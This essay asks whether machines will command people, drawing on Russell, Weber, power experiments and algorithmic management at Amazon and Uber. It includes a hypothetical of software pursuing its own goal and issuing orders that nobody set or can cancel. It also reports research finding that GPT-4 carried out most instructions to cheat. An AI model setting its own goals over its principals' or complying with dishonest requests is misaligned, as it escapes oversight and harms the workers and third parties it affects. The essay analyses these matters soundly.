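# Whether Machines Will Command People as Well as Do Their Work

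## What it would mean for a machine to command people

In his essay *In Praise of Idleness*, published in Harper's in October 1932, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell divided work into two kinds: moving matter at or near the earth's surface, and telling other people to move it. He observed that the first kind is unpleasant and badly paid, while the second is pleasant and well paid. He added that the second can expand indefinitely, because some people give orders and others advise them on which orders to give.

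Debate about automation mostly concerns whether robots and software will do the physical and office work that people are now paid for, and how that will affect wages. Whether machines will also tell people what to do is a separate question. A warehouse could replace all its floor workers with robots while managers still make every decision, or it could keep the workers and let software decide where each of them walks next.

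Both prospects were already present in the play that made "robot" a household word, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920. According to Seton Hill University's guide to the play, it opened in Prague early in 1921 and came out in English in 1923, in a translation that merged two robot characters and toned down the ending. In the first act, set in a factory that makes artificial workers, the company's builder, Alquist, predicts that every worker in the world will be unemployed. The general manager cheerfully agrees, since goods will cost next to nothing. The factory's clerks are already robots, but its managers are human, and when a visitor proposes treating robots like people, one manager jokingly asks whether robots are "to order us about". Ten years later governments are using robot soldiers against civilians, so people in the play rule other people by means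 of robots well before any robot sets out to rule. A robot called Radius complains to the same visitor that humans "only give orders", and he wants to be master over people himself. By the end of the third act his robots have killed the managers, and Radius puts Alquist to work.

### Commands, advice and locked doors

A command is an instruction that people expect its receiver to follow because of who or what gives it, rather than because its content has persuaded the receiver. In 1970 the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff described obedience as "doing what he tells you to do because he tells you to do it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, 2004). Philosophers call such a reason content-independent, because a different order from the same source would have carried the same weight.

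Other ways of steering people can look much like commanding them. Advice gives the receiver a reason to believe something. The encyclopedia's example is a doctor's diagnosis, which has "theoretical" authority, as distinct from the "practical" authority of someone whose directives are reasons to act. A patient who ignores good advice may be foolish, but she has disobeyed nobody. The receiver of a request can refuse it without being at fault. Persuasion works through its content. Once a colleague has shown a worker that the short way runs through aisle 9, she takes it for that reason, no matter who told her. A locked door removes a choice without giving an instruction, so it works just as well on people who cannot read the sign.

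The wording of an instruction seldom shows whether it is advice, persuasion or a command. "Take the next left" is advice on a private car's navigation screen, but it is a command on a courier's handset if the courier's firm treats a wrong turn as misconduct. It usually helps to look at what happens when someone refuses. A person who ignores advice need face only what the advice warned of, and a persuader who fails can only try another argument. A person who refuses a command is reprimanded or penalized, or is at least thought to have done wrong. Software that freezes an account or keeps a van from exceeding 60 miles an hour controls people without commanding them, because it gives them nothing to refuse.

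### Power and authority

Commanding people is one of several ways to have power over them. Most later writers start from the definitions that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in *Economy and Society* (1922). He defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. He used *Herrschaft* for something narrower, the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. He added in *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination* that *Herrschaft* leaves out many ways of exercising power or influence. Russell's essay contains an example of one, landowners who can make others pay for permission to exist and to work. Other people labour for such a landowner even if he never gives an order.

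Who Rules America, a website on the study of power, sets Weber's definition beside a plainer one that the American political scientist Robert Dahl offered in 1957. Under Dahl's definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Social power in this sense covers any means, including locked doors and rents.

Dahl's definition is easier to apply to machines than Weber's, which refers to an actor's own will. In *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of experiments with robots, Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024) point out that it is open to dispute whether a robot has a will, and that when a robot gets its way, the will may belong to its designers, its engineers or its owner. They think every existing definition shares this problem. Dahl's arguably avoids the worst of it, since one can establish that B did something B would not otherwise have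 done without first settling what goes on inside A. But it leaves open whose will B was serving.

Social psychologists often define power as control over things that someone else values. Hou and colleagues point out that a robot can control what people value, such as money or a clear path down a corridor, but it is hard to name anything that a robot values. Under this definition, robots could have power over people but never the reverse, even though people can switch them off. To avoid this result, Hou and colleagues define power as a capacity to influence.

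Authority has two senses. Someone has de facto authority if people generally obey their commands, whether or not they ought to. Someone has legitimate authority if they have a right to command, so that others have a reason to obey. A gang that collects tolls at a bridge may have de facto authority without any legitimate authority. The two are easy to confuse because sociologists who follow Weber tend to call an authority legitimate when its subjects accept it. For most political philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, acceptance alone establishes only de facto authority.

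Those who command still benefit greatly when people accept their authority. In Russell's account of history, warriors and priests at first took the peasants' surplus by force. They later found that they could get many peasants to see hard work as a duty, which reduced the compulsion they needed and the expense of governing. A machine that people believe is entitled to give orders would likewise need fewer penalties to enforce them.

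Even a rightful commander's authority has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a workplace manager whose authority extends only to employees' duties at work. Her directive can set aside an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but it may have no force against the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Philosophers dispute what could give a machine, or the firm behind it, even this limited right to command.

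### Where a machine's power can come from

In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven named five sources, or "bases", of power: reward, coercion, legitimacy, expertise and identification (which they called referent power). Raven later added a sixth, information. Hou and colleagues used the original five to review research on robots and found studies relevant to each, though few of the experimenters had mentioned power.

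Reward is the simplest form of power for a machine to hold, because it only requires control over something people want. Mojgan Hashemian and colleagues had robots give participants gifts, money or, as a social reward, a joke, and on the whole rewards made the robots more influential. Coercion requires the same kind of control, but the findings on it conflict. In one experiment that Hou and colleagues describe, people made more mistakes when a robot punished them, and they complied less with its punishment than with a human's. In another, people found a robot fitness coach less friendly when it used harsh language, but they exercised harder. A scolding is a mild penalty, however, and we can't infer much from either result about a system that can stop someone's wages.

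French and Raven hold that legitimacy comes from a position in a social structure, such as a rank in a firm's hierarchy. Despite its name, it counts as de facto authority in the terms above, because it depends on social acceptance. A machine can hold it because people can appoint a machine to a post. The institution that appoints the machine lends it this authority. Researchers have cast robots as teachers, evaluators and evacuation guides.

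A person has expert power when others credit her with skill or knowledge, and referent power when they admire her or want to be like her. Both depend heavily on appearances. Powers and Kiesler varied a robot's voice and the length of its chin. A male voice made the robot seem more knowledgeable, a short chin made it seem more sociable, and both made people more likely to take its advice. A dominant manner seems to help robots little, since participants who watched videos of a dominant robot found it less trustworthy than a submissive one. Hou and colleagues suspect that a softer approach, even a show of vulnerability, may give a robot more influence, and they consider this one of the dangers.

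Information differs from other bases of power because its force comes entirely from its content. Once a worker has learned that aisle 9 is blocked, the source no longer matters. An instruction that works only in this way is not a command, however large its effect, so a machine could have a great deal of this power without commanding anybody. Expertise is closer to command because people believe the expert for who she is, but they may still decline to act on her judgement. Actual commands rely mostly on legitimacy, backed by reward and coercion. A machine has these only as long as people give it access to the payroll and a place in the organisation chart, unless it can find money and helpers of its own.

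### Language models and AI agents

Software could compute an order and display it long before the current wave of AI. Two newer kinds of system can do more with an order than display it.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can therefore write answers to questions, letters, computer code and instructions to staff. Russell thought that people who advise on what orders to give need skill in persuasive speaking and writing more than knowledge of the subject, and a program trained on human prose can learn that skill.

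An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, payments and web browsing. Many agents run a language model in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model the goal and a description of the situation, and the model writes the next step. The program carries out that step, for example by sending an email or making a payment, and adds the result to the text. The model then writes the following step. An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for and whose goals it is meant to serve.

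The difference matters as soon as the person given an order replies. An older program might display "aisle 14, 40 seconds" and record a failure when the time ran out. An agent could read the worker's message that the shelf is empty, look up where the rest of the stock went, offer her a bonus for the longer walk and, if she declined, ask a staffing firm for someone else.

### Three roles and four tests

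Suppose a warehouse worker hears in her headset that she must fetch an item within 40 seconds. She hears the same words in each of the three cases that follow, but the machine's position toward the people behind it differs.

In the simplest case, a shift supervisor wants the item, decides that 40 seconds is enough and types the order, which the system reads aloud. The machine only relays a person's order, as a loudspeaker would.

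Now suppose that the firm has told the software only that every parcel ordered before four o'clock must leave on the evening truck. The software works out from the customers' orders and the workers' positions that this worker should fetch this item, and it sets her time limit. The machine is then a delegate, because it chooses the commands that serve a person's goal. At 40 seconds an item, she fetches 90 items an hour. If the software calculates one busy afternoon that the truck will be late unless she fetches 100, it lowers the limit to 36 seconds, and no person has decided that she should walk faster.

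The remaining case is more fanciful. Suppose an accident of training has left the software pursuing measurement of how quickly people move as an end in itself. It sends a worker to fetch an item no customer has ordered, because her walk will yield a measurement. The software is then a self-directed commander, which gives orders for ends that no person set.

Four tests separate these cases: who sets the goal, who chooses the order, who enforces it, and who can cancel it.

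| Role | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the order | Who enforces it | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The supervisor | The supervisor | The supervisor, or the software by a fixed rule | The supervisor |
| Delegate | The firm | The software | A manager or the software | The firm, if anyone there is watching |
| Self-directed commander | The software | The software | The software, or staff who take the order for the firm's | Possibly nobody |

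A machine's role depends on who sets the goal and who chooses the orders. How much force its commands have in practice depends on how they are enforced and whether they can be cancelled, which can vary a good deal within a role. A relay that automatically docks a worker's pay for each late item may constrain her more than a delegate whose instructions she can skip without consequence.

A manager may have the right to cancel any order the software gives, yet have time to read almost none of them. If 200 people each fetch 90 items an hour, the software issues 18,000 orders an hour, or five every second. The manager can switch the whole system off, but then the truck does not leave.

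The line between a delegate and a self-directed commander is the hardest to draw, because a competent delegate will adopt intermediate aims that nobody mentioned. It might send a worker to clear an aisle so that others can get through later. One test is whether the software would drop the order if it stopped serving the principal's goal. If the firm cancels the evening truck and the software stops telling workers to clear aisles, it was a delegate all along. If the orders continue and no goal of the firm's explains them, there is reason to suspect that the software is not acting as a delegate.

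A machine is still a delegate when the goal people gave it was badly chosen. If a firm tells software to maximise items per hour, and the software sets a pace at which people injure their backs, the software is still pursuing the firm's own target, even if the firm is appalled by the injuries.

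## Why people would use machines to command others

Relays and delegates act for somebody, so unless a machine sets its own goals, it will command people only because some person or organisation wants it to. The usual explanation is efficiency, since software can assign tasks faster and more cheaply than a supervisor. But some people also like being in command, and that motive could remain after the efficiency reason is gone. Once robots do the work for less, a firm that cares only about costs will stop directing workers, while an owner who enjoys directing people has a reason to keep some on.

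Adam Smith thought the desire to dominate had already overridden efficiency in the case of slavery. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he argued that slave labour is the most expensive kind in the end, because a person who can own nothing has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible. Masters still used slaves wherever the law allowed it and the crop could bear the cost. Smith wrote that "the pride of man makes him love to domineer" and that having to persuade his inferiors mortifies him.

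### Russell on the love of power

Six years after *In Praise of Idleness*, Russell made this motive the subject of a book, *Power* (1938). He thought that power is as basic to social science as energy is to physics, and that wealth, armies and propaganda are forms of it. He argued that once people are moderately comfortable, they pursue power rather than wealth, and may give up wealth to get it.

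*Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes Russell's distinction between wanting power as a means and wanting it as an end. One politician enters public life to get certain laws passed, while another wants personal success and adopts whichever programme seems most likely to bring it. The two may behave identically for years, and an observer can tell them apart only when holding power stops serving any other purpose.

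He also thought that the love of power is very unevenly distributed, and that love of ease or pleasure limits it in most people. But where positions of power are open to competition, those who want power most are the most likely to get it. If he was right, a few people's strong desire to command could matter more than everyone else's weak one.

### What people pay to stay in charge

To measure how much people love power for its own sake, an experimenter has to remove their other reasons for keeping it, such as money, reputation or a preference for a particular outcome. Economists have removed more of these reasons with each new experimental design.

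In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening paired a principal with an agent to choose one of several projects that looked identical at first. One project paid the principal best and another paid the agent best. Either player could put in costly effort to improve the chance of learning which was which. The principal began with the right to choose, but she could hand it to the agent before either put in any effort. An agent with the right to choose has more reason to find out about the projects, so when the agent's best project also paid the principal fairly well, she could expect to earn more by giving the right away. Principals did so in only about 40% of these cases.

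The principals seem to have been reluctant to delegate because they minded the agent overruling them. Pessimism about the agents does not explain the reluctance, because the principals predicted the agents' effort reasonably well. A principal who had delegated, learned which project was best for her and then saw the agent choose the one he preferred was less likely to delegate in the next round than one who had earned the same sum without learning which project was best for her. Principals also delegated more often in a version where the agent could never overrule them, even though delegation was less profitable there.

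In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value the right to decide. They first found the terms on which each principal was just willing to let an agent decide. Each principal then valued two lotteries, one with the payoffs of keeping the decision and one with the payoffs of delegating it, though neither lottery involved making a decision. If she cared only about money, she should have valued the lotteries equally. If she valued the delegation lottery more, the difference was the amount she had been giving up to keep the decision. The large majority of participants placed some value on the right itself.

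In both experiments, the decision affected the principal's own earnings as well as the agent's. She might have kept the decision because she liked deciding for someone else, or because she disliked someone else deciding for her. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not separate the two motives. The difference matters here because a person who only wants to run her own affairs has no need to command anybody.

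*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2019; published in the Journal of Public Economics in 2020) isolated the desire for power over others in an experiment with 288 students at Pennsylvania State University. In each round, a student could accept $12.30 for herself and $12.30 for a stranger, or pay a price of up to $2 for the right to set the stranger's pay anywhere from nothing to $16.30. Her own earnings did not depend on the amount she chose. About 64% of the students paid at least once.

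Some students may have paid because they wanted the stranger to have more, or less. To test this, Pikulina and Tergiman offered the students their own earlier choices again as fixed packages. A student who had paid $1 and given the stranger $5 now chose between $11.30 for herself with $5 for him, and $12.30 each. If she had paid because she cared how much he got, she should have chosen the first package. But in 55% of the cases where students had paid a positive price, they now took the equal split and kept their money. Among the 178 students whose choices followed a consistent pattern, 27.5% would pay to set a stranger's pay but would pay nothing for the same result when it came as a fixed package. They paid up to $1.08 on average, about 9% of what they could have kept. The amounts they gave strangers also varied widely, as one would expect if they did not much care what the stranger got.

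Gomez-Martinez and Herz removed almost all of the participant's own interest in the outcome. They recruited 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Mexico, Poland and Portugal, and could use 1,514 of their responses. Each participant first made ten choices between ways of dividing money between two strangers, so that the experimenters could find two divisions she liked equally. They then asked how much she would pay to choose between those two herself rather than let another participant choose. Participants had no stake in the result and nobody was watching them, yet 41.4% would pay something to keep the choice. Another 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would pay to give it up.

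Participants who wanted the power gave up only 8.2% of their endowment for it, or about 14 pence, and the average across all participants was about 4 pence. The participants also set other people's pay rather than giving them orders, so applying these results to command assumes that people who enjoy having social power over pay would also enjoy commanding. A follow-up questionnaire gives some support to that assumption. Participants who paid more for power approved more of strong leaders or the army governing a country, and put less weight on equality.

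### Dubarle's governing machine

In December 1948 the French friar and philosopher Dominique Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics*, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, in the newspaper Le Monde. The book treated control and communication in animals and machines as a single subject. Dubarle wondered whether machines might also control societies, and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, which would collect information about a population, treat politics as a game with many players and calculate how events would probably unfold. He did not expect one soon, because human affairs are hard to measure and predictions about them are unstable. But he thought a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game and could offer everyone else the choice of "either immediate ruin, or planned co-operation".

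Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) but disagreed about where the danger lay. He thought the machine far too crude to gain control over humanity on its own. The real danger, in his view, was that a person or group would use such machines, "helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. He added that political leaders, with or without such machines, might govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had produced them.

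Dubarle's machine is a delegate, since the state sets the goal and the machine works out the moves. Wiener's reassurance about independent machines rested on the limits of the machines of 1950, so it is weaker now that AI agents can pursue a goal over many steps. His worry about the people who own the machines did not depend on those limits, because a more capable delegate gives its owner more power for as long as it serves him.

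### What a machine offers someone who gives orders

The most obvious advantage of machines is that they let one person command many more people. A person can speak to a roomful of people but can give separate instructions to only a few at a time. The warehouse software in the earlier example issues five orders a second, each for a particular worker. Its owner can use it to direct thousands of people in different places and at all hours, without hiring a foreman for every few dozen.

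A foreman also gets tired, befriends workers and overlooks misconduct. Software that logs every parcel scan keeps working all night, although it misses whatever its sensors do not register. Human deputies can lose motivation too. In the experiment by Fehr and colleagues, between 30% and 50% of the players without the right to decide made no effort at all, even though a little effort would have cost them almost nothing and would almost always have been worth it.

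The third advantage is moral distance. People behave worse when somebody else carries out the act, and they did so before machines could do it. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, participants chose an agent to decide how much to give away on their behalf. They tended to choose whoever would give least, and donations fell.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the go-between is a machine. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned a cent for every point reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the experimenters varied how these participants instructed it. The results were similar in a study of 597 people who had to delegate and one of 801 who could choose whether to.

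| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to specify | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The number, each time | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | What to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Which of three sets of past reports to imitate | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

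Participants who wrote rules had to spell out the lie for the machine to relay, while those who turned a dial towards profit left the machine to infer that profit required lying. The less people had to say, the more of them cheated. The bottom figure is less stark than it looks, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time. But the main pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

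*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment in which 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a language model and a human agent. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, and they requested no more of it from machines than from people. Human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat to the full, although they earned a bonus for complying, while the language model GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a second task, where participants could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, the figures were 26% for people and 61% for the model.

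Three other models also mostly complied. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance more than a general reminder about honesty. All four models were old by 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often, but a principal who can choose between models can pick the one that refuses least. In a further study, Köbis and colleagues found that people preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

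These participants used machines to lie rather than to give orders, so the experiments bear on command only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. A manager who wants drivers to work through their breaks would have to tell a human dispatcher, who might refuse. With software, he can ask for more deliveries per hour and never mention breaks. Köbis and colleagues describe a roughly similar case in which a ride-hailing company's algorithm, with profit as its target, urged drivers to relocate to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. Rulers have always depended on subordinates who could refuse to pass on their orders, and a more compliant go-between weakens that check.

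Delegating to a machine can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which groups contributed to a common fund, knowing that everyone might lose their money if the fund fell short. Groups cooperated more when their members committed in advance by letting artificial agents play for them. Someone who sets a policy beforehand can't give in to temptation halfway through. How delegation affects people's behavior probably depends on whether the machine lets them avoid stating what they want or commits them to what they have stated.

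The principals who want moral distance may also differ from those who love power. In another version of their experiment, Pikulina and Tergiman let students pay to have a computer set the stranger's pay at random, and almost nobody paid for the sake of that power. People who enjoy power apparently want to make the choices themselves. They might prefer a machine that relays their orders, while a principal who would rather not know the details has more use for one that decides for him. However, software that pursues its owner's goal does not choose at random, and the owner may well regard its choices as his own.

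### Whether obedient machines would be enough

People who want to command could perhaps command robots and leave one another alone. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that it is good to have servants provided that nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. By a slave she meant a servant that somebody owns. She thought treating robots as persons would be a mistake, because it would devalue actual people and blur who is responsible for what a robot does. If she is right, ordering robots about wrongs nobody. But she was writing about what people owe to robots, and she did not claim that owning them would satisfy a love of power.

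The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave a reason to think that commanding robots would not satisfy people who want to be masters. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he described two people who each want the other to recognise them as free and independent. They fight until one, fearing death, submits and becomes the other's bondsman. The lord wins recognition, but it doesn't satisfy him because it comes from someone he regards as a mere dependent. The bondsman gains more in the end, because he sees his own independence in the things he makes. By the same reasoning, a robot built to obey has even less to offer a master than a bondsman does, since it could never have withheld its respect.

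Someone who commands to gain recognition would therefore find robots a poor substitute for people. But Hegel's argument counts against human servants too, and lords went on keeping them. Recognition also cannot be the only attraction. In Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment, the Power Game, students paid for the power to set a stranger's pay, even though they acted anonymously and the stranger could not tell whether anyone had set it. *Allure of Power* (2025), which builds on their game, treats recognition as only one of the things that may attract people to power, and separates it from discretion and distribution.

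The most relevant evidence comes from a version in which students set the income of a charity instead of another student's. The range of amounts was the same, but only a negligible fraction of students paid for power as such. A charity differs from a robot, and the students may have felt more warmly towards it than towards a stranger. Still, the result fits the view that people who enjoy power want it over a particular person, and a robot has no pay for them to raise or cut.

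Obedient machines look far more promising for people who mainly want control over their own affairs. The principals in *The Lure of Authority* disliked having an agent overrule them, which a robot that always obeys would never do. An employer of this kind commands people only because he needs things done his way, and if robots do them that way, he may be glad never to give another person an order.

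Going by the figures from Gomez-Martinez and Herz, nearly three in five people would not pay for power over others, and robots might well satisfy them. The other two in five would pay, and if Russell was right, they are more likely to end up in charge. None of these experiments let people who had paid for power over a stranger buy power over a robot instead. If people paid less for power over the stranger when they had that option, robots would be at least a partial substitute for human subordinates.

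## How software already directs workers

Many companies already command people through software. An app sends a driver to a passenger, and a scanner sends a warehouse worker to a shelf. Researchers call it algorithmic management when companies use software to assign, monitor, rate, reward or discipline workers. Much of this software does not use artificial intelligence.

### Six functions

In 1979 Richard Edwards divided an employer's control over work into directing workers, evaluating them and disciplining them. Employers do much of the directing through the speed of the belt on an assembly line, and through job descriptions and rules in an office. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on workplace software, found that employers use such software in six ways, two for each of these tasks.

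Software directs workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending the choices their employer prefers. A food-delivery app, for example, may show a courier only a few of the available shifts. Recommendations are often based on patterns in past data. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict that a texter needed emergency help. Its software moved such messages up the queue, and the wait for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

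Employers evaluate workers by recording data on them as they work, such as how hard a truck driver brakes, and by rating them with scores based on those data or on customers' opinions. Some scores are predictions, such as one consulting firm's ratings of how likely its employees were to quit.

Discipline consists of replacing and rewarding. Replacing means removing a worker and finding a substitute, sometimes automatically, as when a platform closes the account of anyone whose score falls too low. Rewarding means giving those who comply more work, better pay or points in a game.

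A software recommendation can in effect be a command. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose software told salespeople which customers to approach without explaining why. The salespeople earned commission and often thought they knew better, so they made only a show of following it. The company eventually fired many of them.

### One ride

The studies of Uber that Kellogg and colleagues reviewed date mostly from 2015 to 2019, so details of the app may have changed. Before anyone asked for a ride, Uber's software predicted where passengers would outnumber drivers and notified drivers that fares there were likely to rise. A driver who ignored the notification lost only the chance of a higher fare, so it was closer to advice than to a command.

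When a passenger requested a ride, the software used phone locations to match the passenger with a driver. The driver received a brief offer that did not show the passenger's destination, so it was hard for her to judge whether the trip was worth taking. She could let the offer lapse, but it had some of the force of an order, because the app recorded the share of requests each driver did not accept, and a driver with a low acceptance rate could lose her account.

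Once a driver accepted a ride, the app directed her to the passenger and then to the destination, while her phone reported her position, acceleration and braking. If she drove erratically, the app might suggest a rest. If three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe, it urged her to go home. It also counted the trips she cancelled. The app could assign her next ride before the current one ended. She could pause this queue, but it started again after she logged back in and accepted another ride.

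At the end of the ride, the passenger rated the driver. If her average fell too low, the company could deactivate her immediately, and she would receive no more offers. Passengers thus did part of a supervisor's job without a supervisor's responsibilities. Kellogg and colleagues point out that customers may discriminate in their ratings, that nobody holds them to account for it, and that workers have few ways to contest an unfair score.

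### One warehouse shift

Two recent works describe in detail how Amazon directs its warehouse workers. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson followed workers' online forums and interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee under Bernie Sanders, drew on 135 interviews and on documents from workers and the company. Amazon replied that the report was selective and outdated, and noted that it has more than 800,000 frontline workers in the United States. People with complaints were probably more likely to come forward, so the interviews are better evidence of how the system can work than of how often it works that way.

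A picker, who fetches items from storage, starts by scanning the barcode on her badge, which links everything she does afterwards to her name. Her screen or scanner shows her what to fetch and where. Each item, shelf and container also has a barcode, and the system uses her scans to calculate her rate, the number of items she handles in an hour. Pickers told the Senate committee that managers expected up to 450 items an hour, or one every eight seconds. The target varies with the site, the job and the season.

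A timer on each worker's screen counts the seconds since their last scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, and another had to average seven or less. Trips to the toilet and jammed machines counted against the average. Managers can follow this on their laptops and send messages to workers' screens. One packer learned from such a message that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour since six that morning, which put her eighth out of 63.

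The system also records the minutes in which a worker scans nothing, and managers ask the worker to explain them. In December 2023, a worker with 48 idle minutes said she had spent them on several trips to the restroom. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34.

Amazon compares each worker's speed over a week with that of others doing the same job in the same building. It may discipline the slowest 5%, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that this is very rare. In 2020 the policy covered only those in the slowest 5% who also worked at half the expected rate or less. The committee did not know whether this condition still applied.

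Amazon denies having fixed quotas. It says it bases its expectations on what the team at a site is achieving, adjusted for things like the season. The committee called this a word game, but the two accounts are largely compatible. A standard based on the workers' speed rises when they speed up, even without a fixed number. Three people in a group of 60 will also always be in the slowest 5%, however fast everyone works.

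Some software directs managers. In at least several warehouses, a program called Apollo lists the audits that a low-level manager must carry out each day, which managers say target the slowest workers. It also supplies the audit questions, such as whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen. One manager who disliked these audits said that her own superiors judged her by them. Of the three roles, she had taken on that of the relay, passing on orders that a program had chosen.

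Managers still have some discretion, because the records are often wrong. A stopped conveyor belt can lower a packer's rate, and time spent training a colleague looks like idleness unless someone enters a code for it. Managers can accept a worker's explanation and edit the record. Some workers told Cheon and Erickson that being on good terms with the manager helps. Software might reduce favouritism in assigning tasks, but favouritism can return when managers decide whose explanation to believe.

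### Who commands the driver and the picker

In both ride-hailing and Amazon's warehouses, a company sets the goal, such as short waits for passengers or same-day delivery, and software chooses most of the individual instructions to workers. In both cases, the company has therefore delegated authority to software, but the systems differ more in enforcement. The ride-hailing app could withhold work from a driver without a manager's decision, whereas Amazon's software identifies slow workers and a person usually warns them.

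A company can cancel the orders its software gives to warehouse pickers or platform workers. Amazon did this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it temporarily stopped disciplining people for missing speed requirements. A picker can ask a manager to correct a particular record, but a platform worker may have nobody to ask because her contact with the company goes through the app. Kellogg and colleagues suspect that some employers encourage the belief that such systems run themselves, because workers who cannot see who adjusts the targets do not know whom to challenge.

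### How common it is

The broadest figures come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. It defined algorithmic management as using technological tools to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally did. The OECD asked about 15 uses, from assigning schedules to keeping a leaderboard, and grouped them by function.

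| Share of managers whose firms provide such tools | Any tool | To instruct | To monitor | To evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The four European countries have similar overall figures, from 76% in Italy to 81% in France. They differ more on evaluation, where the figure is 27% in Italy and 40% in France.

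These figures do not mean that software commands nine in ten American workers, because the OECD's definition includes collecting data on workers without processing them, and a firm with one scheduling program counts as much as Amazon does. The number of tools a firm uses is a better measure of how extensively it manages workers with software. In the OECD survey, 76% of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had between three and five. Firms were also more willing to let software reward people than punish them. Across all six countries, 23% had tools for rewarding good performance and 14% for sanctioning poor performance.

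### What it does to workers

Injuries at Amazon have caused the most argument. The Senate committee found that in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those in the rest of the industry. Amazon replies that between 2019 and 2023 its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell by 75%, while its deliveries became faster. Both claims could be true, because the committee compared Amazon with other firms and Amazon compared itself with its own past. Neither comparison separates the software's effect on injuries from other causes. Deliveries can get faster without anyone working faster if Amazon keeps its products closer to customers, as it says it does.

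An internal Amazon study from 2020, Project Soteria, came closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. It examined the pandemic pause in discipline for slow work and a temporary increase in workers' time off. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that the study found both policies lowered the risk of injury and recommended making them permanent. Company leaders refused, saying this might harm productivity. Amazon says its economists found the study flawed. It adds that a judge in Washington State heard evidence about the study and ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The pandemic also changed much else in warehouses, so I don't think the study settles the matter.

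A second internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated how many repetitive movements a picker could make in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury increased. Silicon UK gives the figure as 1,940. If each pick counts as one movement, someone picking 350 items an hour would pass that limit in about five and a half hours. Amazon did not adopt the limit. It says the project was a trial of forced breaks and that they did not work.

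Software that chooses a worker's movements can also make the work safer. Amazon says its programs now direct people to pick and stow items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. These are the company's own figures, but less bending and overhead reaching would plausibly reduce strain.

The evidence on how this software affects output is weak. Amazon tells managers, through its auditing program, that workers who play the speed-based games on their screens become 20% more productive over time than those who do not. But the games are voluntary, so those who play may have been keener to begin with. Amazon denies that the games are meant to make people work faster. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online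 marketplace for small tasks, that found no significant difference between AI and human managers in workers' performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to continue. However, people doing short online tasks have less at stake than a warehouse picker who depends on her job.

Kellogg and colleagues report that most tasks on Mechanical Turk paid one or two dollars an hour while a few paid ten to twenty, so workers risked wasting time waiting for the better-paid ones. Some platforms also changed pay rapidly without telling workers why. Ratings, however, helped some people earn a living. Clients on online platforms at first discriminated against workers from poorer countries, but reliable data on the quality of their work allowed those workers to overcome the stereotype.

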